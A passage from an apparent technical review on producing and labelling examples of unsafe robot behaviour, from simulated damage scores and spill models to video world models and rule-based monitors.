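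Policies did better when they were trained on demonstrations from people who could see the health bars, or on filtered data. One filter dropped every demonstration in which any object's health fell below 95. A finer one dropped only the time steps followed by damage within eight steps. If a cup starts to tip ten steps before the water lands, this filter keeps the start of the mistake and removes the rest.

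In both cases, the harmful data was discarded. The policies weren't trained on it as negative examples, and no constraint was fitted to it. The result shows that a damage score is useful for filtering demonstrations, but it isn't evidence that robots learn safety from unsafe examples.

The experiments with reinforcement learning come closer to that. The policy received its usual task reward minus a penalty for damage:

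reward = task reward − w × (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage),

where w sets how much damage matters compared with the task. For Move Cup of Water, Balaji and colleagues began with a policy that had learned from 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. It always delivered the cup, but only 20% of its deliveries were safe. After 30,000 steps of practice with the penalty, all of them were. On Shelve Cereal Box, safe completions rose from 13% to 33%. On Place Plate, a policy that practised with the task reward alone learned to drop the plate, since that was the fastest way to get it to the counter. It was almost never safe, while a policy with the penalty was safe more than 80% of the time.

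To make their framework compatible with existing methods for safe reinforcement learning, Balaji and colleagues also describe a version that maximizes the task reward while keeping the expected damage within a fixed budget. Under a penalty, a policy can cause any amount of damage if the reward is large enough. The budget prevents this, but it limits only the average damage across runs. A policy that smashes one glass in every 20 runs would satisfy a budget of 5, because it loses an average of 5 points per run.

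In all of these simulated results, the policy was trained and evaluated with the same score. If a threshold is wrong, training and evaluation share the error, and an unsafe policy can look perfectly safe.

### A capable policy that breaks things

Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, a VLA policy from NVIDIA, without extra training. The table shows some of the tasks. Average health is calculated over all runs, including unsuccessful ones.

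| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door (OmniGibson) | 92% | 4% | 33.6 |
| Turn on stove (RoboCasa) | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Ignite wood (OmniGibson) | 60% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Move food from counter to microwave (RoboCasa) | 20% | 20% | 29.3 |

On the microwave door, GR00T does very well on the usual measure, but only about one run (4%) was both successful and safe. The damage could be to the door or the robot, and somebody chose the damage threshold for each, so the 4% might change a lot with different thresholds. The result is therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

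In the last row, by contrast, every run that moved the food did so safely, but the average health was only 29.3. If the safe runs kept their full health, the runs that failed the task must have averaged about 12, so they also did a lot of damage.

### Twenty trials on a real arm

In the most important test, Balaji and colleagues transferred two policies from OmniGibson to a real Franka Panda arm and ran each one ten times on shelving a cereal box and ten times on pouring water. One policy had learned from demonstrations by people who couldn't see the health bars, and the other from the filtered collection. Both received the objects' positions directly instead of finding them in camera images.

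| Outcome over 20 trials | Without health information | Filtered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 70% | 75% |
| Completed safely | 5% | 65% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour fell by 60 percentage points, from 15 of 20 runs to 3 of 20. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from about 30 to 77 points. The improvement is almost certainly real, but it could be half as large as measured. Part of it may also come from the health bars, because the filtered collection included demonstrations by people who could see them.

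These numbers also support distinguishing task failure from harm. Thirteen of the first policy's 15 unsafe runs completed the task, so a filter based on task success would have kept most of them.

Real objects have no simulated damage score, so the researchers judged the real runs by eye. They counted a run as unsafe if, for example, the robot toppled a fragile object or spilled water on the laptop. This makes the test independent of the damage score, but the test can't show whether 15 N is the right threshold for a wine glass. Almost any threshold would flag a bottle that falls off a shelf. The crude score was good enough for accidents this obvious, but nobody has checked it on borderline ones.

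### Thresholds from material data

Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *ManiPhysicsBench*, object to damage criteria that people set by hand, and also to using one threshold wherever the robot grips an object. Their alternative calculates a new threshold for every grasp:

1. A policy performs the task in an ordinary simulator, where objects are rigid and cannot break. The simulator records where the gripper's two jaws touch the object and the largest force they sustain.
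2. A second program builds a detailed model of the object from its shape and material. It presses on the model at the recorded points with increasing force until the material cracks or deforms too much.
3. If the recorded force is higher than the force at which this happened, the grasp counts as damaging.

The material data come from published measurements. For an egg, the model uses a shell 0.36 mm thick with a tensile strength of 19.9 MPa. In Park and colleagues' comparison with laboratory tests on half eggshells, the model's predictions differed from the measured breaking loads by 8% to 21%. The model is much more reliable than a guess, but it can't determine whether a grip 10% below the threshold is safe.

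Park and colleagues tested ten VLA policies in the SimplerEnv simulator. On the fragile and moderately fragile objects, the policies completed the task in 48.3% of runs on average, but did so without damage in only 13.5%. Nine of the ten never moved an egg safely, although one of those nine completed the move in 91.7% of its runs. The policies mostly commanded the gripper to open or close fully, much as they had learned to do from their training data. When Park and colleagues trained a policy on data with gentler grips for delicate objects, safe completions rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but total completions fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. The new policy had also learned from a different mix of data, so the gentler grips may not explain the whole change.

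This approach covers only damage from squeezing. It doesn't count an egg as damaged when it rolls off the counter, or a laptop when it is under a stream of water. Park and colleagues have not yet compared the predictions with breakages in tests with a real robot.

For some objects, a gripper that measures force can provide the numbers more directly. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) gives working ranges for real food, such as 0.9 to 1.8 N for a chip and 2 to 5 N for tofu. The researchers judged damage by eye. In DamageSim, an object without its own settings gets a default threshold of 30 N. With that default, two fingers could each squeeze a chip with 15 N, more than eight times the top of its working range, and DamageSim would record the chip as intact.

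### Marbles, pendulums and real water

Simulating liquids takes a lot of computation, so researchers often replace them with something simpler. In *Robot Pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) simulated 6,000 pours using marbles 1.5 cm across instead of liquid. They varied how full the first container was and the size of the second one, but kept the robot's movement the same. A pour counted as a spill if at least one marble missed the second container.

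Small differences often decided the outcome. In one example, the robot poured from a half-full container into one whose rim was 70% as wide, and nearly always spilled. Maldonado and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimated that the chance of a spill would drop to 50% with a rim 87% as wide and to 20% with a rim 89% as wide.

They also used this model to repair failed pours. In a separate set of 3,000 pours, 1,216 spilled. For 1,191 of these, they used the model to find a rim width that should prevent the spill, and the new width worked 88.7% of the time. They wanted to help a robot correct itself, but the method also produces more than a thousand matched pairs of pours, one that spills and one that doesn't, which differ only in the second container. These pairs are very useful for learning where a constraint's boundary lies.

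However, the boundary is for marbles, and water behaves differently. It clings to the lip of a cup, runs down the outside and splashes when it lands. Each marble has a volume of about 1.8 ml, so the data can't include a smaller spill. The label is also the same whether one marble or twenty are lost, while under DamageSim's rule, twenty particles of water on a laptop cause no harm. Both rules are defensible for their own purpose, but examples labelled under them can't simply be mixed.

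Carrying a cup needs much less simulation than pouring from one. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) treat the sloshing water as a pendulum that swings when the cup speeds up or slows down. The pendulum's length depends on the cup's radius and the water's depth, both of which can be measured with a ruler. For a deep cup 8 cm across, the pendulum is about 2.2 cm long.

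The angle β between the pendulum and the cup's axis gives the height of the slosh, which for a round cup of radius R is R × tan β. This converts easily into a constraint. If the still water is a distance g below the rim, then

c(x) = R tan β − g,

and the water spills when c(x) is greater than zero. For the 8 cm cup with 1 cm of free space, that happens at about 14 degrees.

Hynninen and Kyrki checked the model with real water on a Franka arm that had to stop suddenly. With a limit of 5 degrees, the measured slosh was 5.0 to 6.2 degrees. A controller that braked smoothly without modeling the water reached 26.4 degrees, enough to lift the surface by 2 cm. When they deliberately made the model's pendulum 50% too long, the slosh was 7.7 degrees. A fairly large error in the pendulum's length thus produced a modest error in the result, unlike the threshold for the wine glass.

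The pendulum model fits cylinders and boxes but not every mug, and it becomes inaccurate when the water moves violently. It can show that a spill is about to begin, but the simulator has to model the water as particles to compute whether it will reach the laptop.

Another option is to record real spills with nothing nearby to damage. Abderezaei, Pasricha and colleagues (2024) recorded 700 movements of containers for *Clutter-Aware Spill-Free Liquid Transport via Learned Dynamics*, 655 by people and 45 by a robot. Some people followed zigzag paths or held cups upside down. A classifier trained on these recordings predicted spills with 94% accuracy on held-out movements. It was right in 11 of 12 tests with an unfamiliar beaker but only 8 of 12 with a round flask, because the container description it used as input couldn't represent curved sides. A laptop underneath a cup doesn't affect whether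 the cup spills, so a laboratory can record the spills safely without one and add it later in simulation.

### Simulating the crack itself

When a glass's health value reaches zero, the glass keeps its shape. The robot can still pick up the "broken" glass, and there are no shards on the floor for it to avoid. *SceneAgent* (Hollis, Fan and Yang, 2026) simulates the fragments too. It turns scans and videos of real places into simulated scenes, and in some of these a ceramic jar falls and shatters.

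One simulation of a breaking jar divides the jar's scanned surface into patches, gives each patch a wall 4.5 mm thick and joins neighbouring patches with bonds. A bond breaks permanently once the stress in the wall exceeds the material's strength. Cracks can only follow the borders between patches, and the pieces then move as separate objects.

This looks far more realistic than a health bar, but a scan can't measure how strong a jar is. Hollis and colleagues assign the same values to every vessel, including a tensile strength of 6 MPa and a stiffness of 6 GPa, and call them engineering assumptions. In a simple elastic impact, the peak stress grows with the square root of the drop height, so a jar with twice the assumed strength, 12 MPa, would survive a fall from about four times as high. A drop that shatters the simulated jar might then leave the real one unharmed.

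The system's automatic export doesn't include the fracture scenes, so the researchers built each one separately, with scripted robot movements. The export format also has no standard way to describe fractures or fluids, so anyone who wants them in another simulator has to set them up again there.

### Gentle hands for tofu

A policy can also learn to be gentle without anybody deciding when an object breaks. Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained an arm to pick up and push simulated tofu. The simulator represents the tofu as particles and computes the stress at each one. The policy pays a penalty proportional to

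(0.8 × s_top + 0.2 × s_mean)²,

where s_mean is the average stress and s_top is the median among the 10% of particles under the most stress. An average alone would miss a hard pinch at one corner, while the single highest value jumps around too much to learn from. Squaring the sum makes high stresses especially costly.

With the penalty alone, the policy learned not to touch the tofu, so it never picked it up. It completed the tasks only when it was also given 20 human demonstrations or first practised on a rigid block. It then reduced the stress by 36.5% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. For picking up a cylinder of tofu, the full method cut the peak stress from 32,879 to 16,915 Pa and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%.

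The 36.5% is a simulated figure, because nobody can see the stress inside real tofu. To test the policies on a real arm, Ikemura and colleagues had them pick up a foam block soaked with water and measured how much water they squeezed out:

| Policy | Peak stress on simulated tofu cube | Water lost from real foam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20,018 Pa | 41.9% |
| Penalty, demonstrations and rigid-block practice | 15,107 Pa | 21.7% |
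| Penalty and demonstrations | 12,766 Pa | 10.0% |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, which is good evidence that the simulated stress measures something real, even with only ten trials per policy. The gentler policies also kept real tofu intact, but the researchers ran too few of those trials to give a rate, partly to avoid wasting food.

They didn't measure the stiffness of their tofu either. During training, they varied it between 5,000 and 10,000 Pa, a range meant to include the real value, so the policy had to be gentle enough for any stiffness in that range. This works for training a policy, but a constraint learner also needs the stress at which tofu breaks, because a stress of 15,000 Pa can be labeled unsafe only if tofu is known to break at less than that.

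### Choosing how much physics to compute

DamageSim's main advantage is that it can be used with many existing tasks. It uses quantities that robot simulators already compute, and it is compatible with 1,000 BEHAVIOR-1K activities and 360 RoboCasa tasks once the objects have settings. The drawback is that somebody has to supply those settings for every object. Balaji and colleagues suggest that language models could do much of this work. That would save time, but the settings would still be guesses rather than measurements. In SceneAgent, a neural network trained on labels from a VLM already helps to estimate the physical properties of scanned objects.

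More detailed models need more parameters, and errors in them are harder to notice. DamageSim lists the wine glass's threshold in a table, where an engineer can find and change it. In the fracture model, the breaking point depends on strength, stiffness, wall thickness and the pattern of patches together. All four are assumed, which is easy to forget when the shards look convincing. More detail improves the labels only when the extra parameters are measured, as they largely are for the egg. The pendulum is cruder than any of these models, but its spill predictions are among the most trustworthy because it needs only a cup's dimensions.

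For most household objects, good measurements don't exist yet, but an engineer can label every run using a range of thresholds instead of a single value. If the wine glass might break at any load between 10 and 30 N, then 5 N is safe and 40 N is unsafe wherever the threshold falls in that range. The 20 N knock from the earlier example could be either, so it should be left out of the training set, or labelled unsafe if overcautious behaviour is acceptable.

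The size of the uncertain group also shows which thresholds are worth measuring. If thousands of runs depend on the threshold for wine glasses, breaking a dozen real ones to measure it would be worth the cost. The threshold for water on a laptop is harder to determine, because the same splash might run off one keyboard and short-circuit another.

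## Generating failures with learned video models

To simulate a spill with physics, an engineer has to model the cup, the water and the laptop, and then estimate how much water the laptop can take. With a learned video model, the engineer can skip this work and start from a photograph of a real table with the laptop already on it. Given the photograph and a list of robot movements, the model generates a video of what might happen next.

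Learned video models can generate realistic videos of accidents. But they are trained mostly on recordings of robots succeeding, so they often show a robot delivering a cup safely when its movements should have made it drop the cup.

### From a photograph to a video

An *action-conditioned* video model is a world model whose predictions are video frames. It takes a starting image and the robot's actions, and generates the frames that follow. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, describe how this works in Cosmos 3, a world model from NVIDIA. A compression network turns each training video into a shorter list of numbers, x₀. The training program then mixes these with random noise ε:

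x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

Here t runs from 0 (the original video) to 1 (pure noise). Another network, v, learns the direction from the video to the noise by minimising

‖v(x_t, t, context) − (ε − x₀)‖².

The context includes the starting image and the robot's actions. To generate a new video, the program starts from pure noise and uses v to remove the noise in small steps, until what remains is a video that fits the context.

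Neither formula contains gravity, weight or friction. If the cup falls when the gripper opens in the generated video, it falls because objects fell in similar training videos.

### Spoiling the grasp

The system in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, called Dream2Fix, turns recordings of successful real runs into videos of failures. For each recording, it finds the key frames at which the gripper opens or closes, changes the robot's actions around them, and has a world model called Ctrl-World generate the result. It makes four kinds of change:

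- The gripper closes too late.
- The gripper closes too weakly.
- The gripper doesn't close at all.
- The hand approaches slightly to one side, because the program has added random noise to its horizontal position.

The researchers chose these four failures because current world models can reproduce them reliably, rather than for how often they happen or how much damage they do. All four are grasping errors. A robot might drop a full cup if its grip is weak or knock it over if its hand is misplaced, but the other two errors would mostly leave the cup standing where it was.

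Many of the generated clips are unusable, so Dream2Fix puts each one through four checks:

| Check | How it works |
|---|---|
| Outcome and picture quality | A VLM compares the clip with the successful recording and judges whether the task failed and whether the picture is badly distorted |
| Commanded motion | A network estimates from the images how far the hand moved, and the program compares this with the commanded movement |
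| Joint limits | Another network estimates the arm's joint angles, and the program rejects impossible positions, speeds and accelerations |
| Continuity | The program tracks 100 points through the clip and looks for jumps, flicker and distortion |

For the motion check, let Δs be the hand movement requested from the model and Δŝ the movement visible in the clip. The clip passes if ‖Δŝ − Δs‖ ≤ τ, where the researchers set τ using real successful runs. Together, the checks rejected 41.9% of the clips and left more than 120,000 pairs of failures and corrections. The program can write each correction automatically from the change it made.

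The motion check tracks the hand but not the cup. If the gripper opens as commanded and the cup stays hanging in the air, the clip can pass this check, and the VLM has to detect the problem. None of the checks tests whether anything was harmed.

The researchers trained a VLM on these clips to diagnose failures and suggest corrections. Its corrections scored 81.3% for accuracy on synthetic clips but only 47.2% on 100 real runs, where the best model not trained on the clips scored 37.4%. A real robot following its corrections recovered in 46% of 50 runs, compared with 36% when following suggestions from Gemini 3 Flash.

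The training didn't help with the simpler question of whether a run had succeeded. On the real runs, the trained VLM was right 82% of the time and the original 93%. But the researchers call these runs a failure test set, so a model could score well by answering "failed" nearly every time. The original VLM may have done this, since it was right only 57% of the time on the synthetic test.

### Why the cup arrives anyway

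*MiraBench* measures how often generated clips show success when the robot's actions should have caused a failure, a tendency it calls *optimism bias*. Models that take robot commands as input showed the failure in only 12.8% to 48.7% of cases. Further training on successful runs raised one model's score for completing normal tasks from 14 to 92, but its rate of showing failures fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. A larger version of the model did no better. Nobody ran the altered actions on a robot, so some might have succeeded.

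In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted Ctrl-World, the model behind Dream2Fix, to their own robot using only successful runs of picking up and placing a cup. They then gave the model the actions from 71 runs that had failed on the real arm. For 65 of these, the end of the generated video was closer to a recording of a success than to the recording of the failure.

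This measure compares compressed images and probably overstates the problem. On a separate set of 15 failed runs, it counted 13 of the adapted model's predictions as successes, while a majority of human raters counted eight. Even by the human count, the model showed success for about half of the failing actions, which makes it a poor source of accident examples.

Xu and colleagues also give an argument for why training allows this. Suppose each starting scene x in the data comes with only one course of action, a = π(x). Take any model f(x, a) that predicts whether the run will succeed, and define h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which uses only the scene and ignores the action it receives. f and h make the same prediction on every training example, so they have the same training error. A real network won't necessarily end up like h, but nothing in the data rules this out. A classifier that labels every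 state "safe" fits a set of safe demonstrations for much the same reason.

The approach is partly circular, because engineers turn to video models when they have few recordings of accidents, and a model trained without such recordings tends not to show accidents. Filters such as those in Dream2Fix can discard false successes, but they can't add accidents the model never generates. The remaining clips will therefore overrepresent failures the model generates easily, which may be why fumbled grasps are so common among them.

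### Starting from real failures

To give the model examples of failure, Xu and colleagues altered the actions in successful runs, carried out the altered versions on the real arm, and recorded what happened. They then continued training Ctrl-World on 90 of the failures, 24 altered runs that had still succeeded, and 31 ordinary successes. In two evaluations on new runs, the retrained model had 10 false successes out of 30, compared with 27 out of 30 for a model given the same amount of training on successes alone.

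Failures that share a beginning with a success seem to be especially useful. In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures of this kind, made by altering successful runs, with training on 140 failures from a policy's own attempts. After training on the altered runs, the model scored successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones from the same starting point. After training on the policy's failures, the difference was 0.014. The test runs were also altered successes, which favours the model trained on altered runs. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training on altered actions, which reduced its world model's average error in predicting policies' success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

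A model can also avoid false successes by predicting failure every time. On one group of LIBERO tasks, Xu and colleagues' repaired model rated only 2.5% of failing runs as successes, but also 99.4% of successful runs as failures. Anyone using a video model to generate unsafe examples should therefore test it on safe actions too.

For household hazards, the main drawback is that somebody has to carry out the failing actions first. Dropping a cup on an empty table is easy enough, but dropping it on a working laptop could damage the laptop. One kind of failure also doesn't reliably teach the model about others. For example, repairing the model on the cup task didn't clearly help when the robot had to pick up a cube.

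*FailureGen*, from a team at NVIDIA, reuses recorded failures in new scenes. A failed run (the *donor*) supplies the robot's motion, and a successful run (the *host*) supplies the scene. The program inserts the donor's motion into the host's run, starting from the host arm's current position, and can shift the motion sideways or change its size. A version of Cosmos 3 trained on both successes and failures then generates a clip of about three seconds. For example, if a robot dropped a cup over a carpet, the program could replay the same slip above a laptop in another recording.

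A transferred motion may not have the same result in the new scene, so the team labels each clip by what it shows. In their main experiment, a two-armed robot picked up reels of electronic components, passed them from one arm to the other and stacked them. The team combined each of 27 failures with two successful scenes and generated two versions of every combination, making 108 clips. They selected 75 of these as failures, of which 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one.

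They then trained a failure detector with and without the 75 clips and tested it on real recordings from a separate session. Average precision, which is higher when a detector finds failures with few false alarms, was 0.51 with the clips and 0.41 with real data alone.

| Training data | Failures found | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, equal numbers of failure and normal moments | 21 of 36 | 4 of 41 | 0.31 |
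| Real, five normal moments per failure moment | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 | 0.41 |
| Real plus generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 | 0.51 |

The team calls this comparison preliminary, and the table supports that. Adding generated clips let the detector catch five more failures, but changing the mix of real examples had already let it catch seven more. The team also corrected or excluded some test recordings after inspecting false alarms, although they scored all the detectors on the same final set. In a follow-up with more household-like tasks, the generated clips raised a small VLM's accuracy from 84.4% to 97.0% for putting a can in a drawer, but made no difference for putting tubes in a rack.

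None of these tests involved harm beyond a dropped object. The donor's motion shows how a cup leaves the gripper, but the model needs other videos to learn what water does to a keyboard.

### Rewarding plausible failures

Tu and colleagues try to teach a video model about failure without any failure videos. They alter the actions in successful runs, have the model generate four clips for each altered version, and use reinforcement learning to make the higher-scoring clips more likely. The score depends on whether the robot moves as commanded (weighted 0.4) and whether the clip is physically plausible (weighted 0.6), so failing the task doesn't lower it. A VLM judges plausibility by answering eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object floats without support or passes through another.

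Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Tu and colleagues rewarded plausibility alone, the model tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved, or plausible motion that contradicted the commands. With both parts, it followed the robot's actions almost equally well in 100 successful and 100 failed real runs. Six earlier models had errors 1% to 60% larger on the failed runs than on the successful ones. However, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on robot recordings, which cut the error over all 200 runs from 1.108 to 0.424. Adding videos of people handling objects, and training the model to predict how points in the scene move, lowered it to 0.355. Reinforcement learning then lowered it only to 0.332.

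This training can prevent impossible accidents, but it often can't determine whether an accident should happen. If the altered command opens the gripper, the VLM's instructions allow the object either to fall or to stay held while the fingers visibly touch it. The score for following commands should penalise fingers that stay shut. But whether a full cup slips out of a half-open gripper depends on friction and weight, which neither score measures.

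### Describing the accident in words

Researchers can avoid the bias towards success by explicitly describing a failure in the text prompt. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for part of its collection of 438 videos of household robots behaving dangerously. A language model listed hazards, drawing partly on hospital injury statistics, and adapted them to six areas of the home. For each scene, the researchers then gave Veo 3.1, a video model from Google DeepMind, physical rules to follow and a numbered sequence of events that included the mistake and its consequences. People watched the results and discarded clips that broke basic physical laws.

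The other videos come from the BEHAVIOR simulation platform. Some show dangerous moments from existing recordings, and others show new runs in which a person deliberately steered the simulated robot into unsafe situations.

For every video, annotators marked when the robot began moving towards danger, when harm became very likely, when it happened and when the event ended. Pu and colleagues call the moment when harm becomes very likely the *point of no return* and set the deadline for intervening 200 milliseconds before it, which provides the kind of early label a safety filter needs.

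People find the moment hard to identify by eye. Two annotators differed by 0.80 seconds on average, four times the 200-millisecond margin. The researchers annotated 238 of the videos again to settle disagreements, so each video has a single agreed time, but that time may still be off by more than 200 milliseconds. The best VLM tested warned between the start of the danger and the deadline in 22% of videos, and too early in 54%.

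The Veo clips also lack the commands that would have produced the robot's motion, so they can help train a camera-based monitor but not a constraint c(x,u) that depends on the action u. All 438 videos show dangerous situations, so training a classifier would also require safe examples.

### Editing the scene and running the policy

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, use a video model to find out what an existing policy would do near a hazard. They trained Veo 2 further on robot data to predict video from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. An image editor adds the hazard to a photograph of a real scene, and another version of Veo 2 generates the views from the robot's other three cameras. The policy takes these images as input and outputs actions, the video model generates the next images, and the cycle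 repeats for eight seconds.

A language model proposes the scenes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps only those in which the danger depends on both the picture and the request. For example, "close the laptop" qualifies if a pair of scissors is lying on the keyboard. An instruction to pour bleach on an electronic device is excluded because a filter could reject it without running the policy.

In that scene, the policy closed the laptop on the scissors. In another, it was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand next to the block. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved as predicted. They don't report how many scenes they generated, how many looked unsafe or whether any predictions failed to replicate. The two cases therefore show that the method can find real problems, but not how often the failures it predicts happen on a real robot.

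The props confirmed the robot's choice of action. Closing the lid was clearly a bad idea, even without knowing how much force would crack the screen. Video models seem most useful for this part of an accident, before objects make contact, and a constraint such as "remove objects from the keyboard before closing the laptop" requires little information beyond that.

The same team compared predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, mostly of ordinary tasks without hazards. The video model ranked the policies well, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. This seems to contradict the bias towards success, but the model may handle contact with small objects badly, so that some good grasps fail in the video. It could still turn some real failures into successes, which an average success rate would not reveal. In one clip, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper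 was handling another.

### What a camera can't record

Generated video has a clear advantage over a physics simulator as training material for household robots because it looks more realistic. A clip made from a photograph of a real kitchen looks much more like what the robot's cameras will capture than a rendered kitchen does.

But a video contains no forces or temperatures. A gripper squeezing a wine glass looks nearly the same at 10 N as at 30 N, and a hot pan can look exactly like a cold one. DamageSim's formulas would lack their inputs, so a person or a VLM has to judge the harm from the picture. A generated break doesn't measure the glass's strength either, since the model might generate an unbroken glass from different starting noise.

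If all the safe examples are real recordings and all the unsafe ones are generated, a classifier could also learn to recognise generated video instead of danger. FailureGen's main result can't be due to this shortcut, because all the test recordings were real. In the follow-up, the team also generated clips from the motion in successful runs, so that generated video was no longer a sign of failure.

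## Labelling generated runs and fitting a constraint

The generators described so far can produce thousands of runs in which a robot carries a cup past a laptop. Each run, or preferably each moment, needs a label before a learning algorithm can use it. In a simulator, a program can compute the label from the exact positions of the objects. The engineer then fits a constraint to the labels. The constraint has to stop the robot early enough to prevent harm without stopping it all the time.

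### A jar that must stay on the table

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, built 200 household tasks in OmniGibson, with a monitor that checks written rules at every step. In one group of tasks, the robot has to close a jar with a can of beans inside and then carry it. The rule is

(ON(jar, table) W CLOSED(jar)) and G(INTACT(jar)).

INTACT means the jar hasn't fallen to the floor and leans by no more than 30 degrees. W stands for "weak until", so the jar must stay on the table until its lid is closed, or until the recording ends if the lid never closes.

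An ordinary "until" would also require the lid to close at some point, so a robot that never moved would break the rule when the recording ended. The weak "until" avoids labelling this task failure as a safety violation.

Before the run starts, software converts the first half of the rule into a small machine with three states: waiting, cleared and violated. At each step the machine reads two facts from the simulator and updates its state. In this run, the robot lifts the jar too early:

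| Step | Robot's action | On table | Lid closed | Machine's state | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches for the jar | Yes | No | Waiting | Safe |
| 2 | Lifts it | No | No | Violated | Unsafe |
| 3 | Puts it back | Yes | No | Violated | Unsafe |
| 4 | Closes the lid | Yes | Yes | Violated | Unsafe |

If the robot had closed the lid at step 2, the machine would have moved to "cleared", and lifting the jar at step 3 would have been safe.

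The machine can't leave the "violated" state. This makes sense for judging a whole run, because closing the lid afterwards doesn't put spilled beans back in the jar. It works badly for fitting a constraint, since the last row labels a closed jar standing on a table as unsafe. An engineer should keep the step where the label changes and discard or relabel the steps after it.

When a rule depends on earlier events, as with the contaminated tool, the simulator's current state isn't enough to determine the label. Peng and colleagues therefore add the machine's state to the simulator's state, and a constraint learner also needs both.

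### Rules for noisy recordings

In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) apply rules of this kind to policies in RoboCasa and LIBERO. They made several changes because translating the rules literally gave wrong verdicts.

One rule requires an object to settle after the robot releases it. Without a deadline, a monitor could report a violation only at the last frame of the run, so the rule allows 100 frames, or five seconds, for the object to settle. Simulated contact also flickers, so a held object can seem to leave the gripper for a single frame. To avoid recording a false release, the monitor waits for five consistent frames before changing its record of what the robot is holding.

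Their monitors can also restart after a violation, once a stated condition is met, such as the forbidden contact ending. One run can therefore yield several violations, each with a beginning and an end. This is much better for constraint learning than labelling the rest of the run unsafe after the first violation.

As with the damage formulas, the accuracy of the labels depends on how violations are defined and where the thresholds are set. Huang and colleagues count forbidden contact only if it lasts more than 20 frames, or one second, and they don't measure its force. A knock that shatters a wine glass could therefore be too brief to count, while a light touch lasting slightly over a second would be labelled a violation. Peng and colleagues count a spill only when a container has lost more than 15% of its liquid particles, so a robot could pour a tenth of a cup's liquid over the laptop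 without it counting as a spill.

To check for false alarms, Huang and colleagues ran their monitors on successful human demonstrations. In the RoboCasa tasks, the monitors found violations in 0.73% of the cases they checked, compared with 6.6% for trained policies. A human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations found in the demonstrations from both simulators. With a sample of 81, up to about 4% of such alarms could still be wrong. The reviewer looked at only 19 "safe" verdicts, too few to estimate how many violations the monitors miss.

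Peng and colleagues use the labels to discard unsafe runs. Their motion planner generates attempts at each task, and they keep only those that reach the goal without breaking a rule, so the 8,000 demonstrations they released contain no violations. The negative examples are in the test runs of policies trained on these demonstrations, where between 6% and 21% of the successful runs broke a rule on the way to the goal. Peng and colleagues suggest using violations as a training signal but have not yet tried it.

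### Asking a vision-language model

A monitor needs facts such as "closed" or "spilled", and somebody has to define each one in terms of what the simulator records. Generated video has no such record, and even in a simulator it can be hard to write a formula for whether a stack of plates looks unstable. A VLM could label these cases if it were accurate enough.

Tabbara and colleagues tested this on scenes where the simulator provided the correct answer. They placed a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book near the likely path of a robot arm in LIBERO scenes, and named one or two of them as objects to avoid. The VLA policy π0.5 then attempted ordinary tasks without being given the constraint. This produced 5,000 trajectories in about five days on one graphics processor. Of these, 88.6% violated the constraint and only 26.5% completed the task.

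They took 250 unsafe and 250 safe frames from this collection and asked eleven VLMs to label them. Each model received the constraint in words and two camera views. A frame was unsafe if the robot, or something it was holding or pushing, was touching a forbidden object, or if that object had toppled. Five of the results were:

| Model | Unsafe frames recognised | Safe frames recognised | Overall accuracy |
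|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50% by calling every frame safe, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The best model missed 44% of the unsafe frames. A constraint trained on its labels would be fitted to many examples in which touching the wine bottle is labelled safe. Newer models have come out since and would probably do better.

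Part of the problem was basic perception. Gemini correctly named the object closest to the gripper in 73% of frames, and GPT-5.5 in only 52%. Judging whether a robot is touching a bottle is hard without knowing which object is the bottle and whether the arm is in front of it or behind it.

Short clips didn't help. On 276 clips of ten frames each, the best model scored 54.7%. About 68% of the clips contained a violation, so answering "unsafe" every time would have beaten all eleven models.

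For some constraints, a simple measurement can replace the VLM. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a real arm that sweeps small objects across a table, with a photograph showing where they must not end up. The labels come from the positions of the objects' centres in the camera image, and 300 labelled trajectories train the part of the system that recognises failure. This works because the rule concerns only where the objects are, so it wouldn't work for a rule about a hot pan or a cracked glass.

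### From violations to points of no return

A safety filter must also identify the last moment at which the robot can still stop. The annotators of HomeSafe-Bench found this moment hard to mark by eye. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, calculates it from the violations alone.

As in the laptop's safety filter, h(s) is negative only when state s violates the constraint. Here it can be the distance from the hand to the forbidden column of air. The value V of a state is then

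V(s) = min{h(s), max V(next s)},

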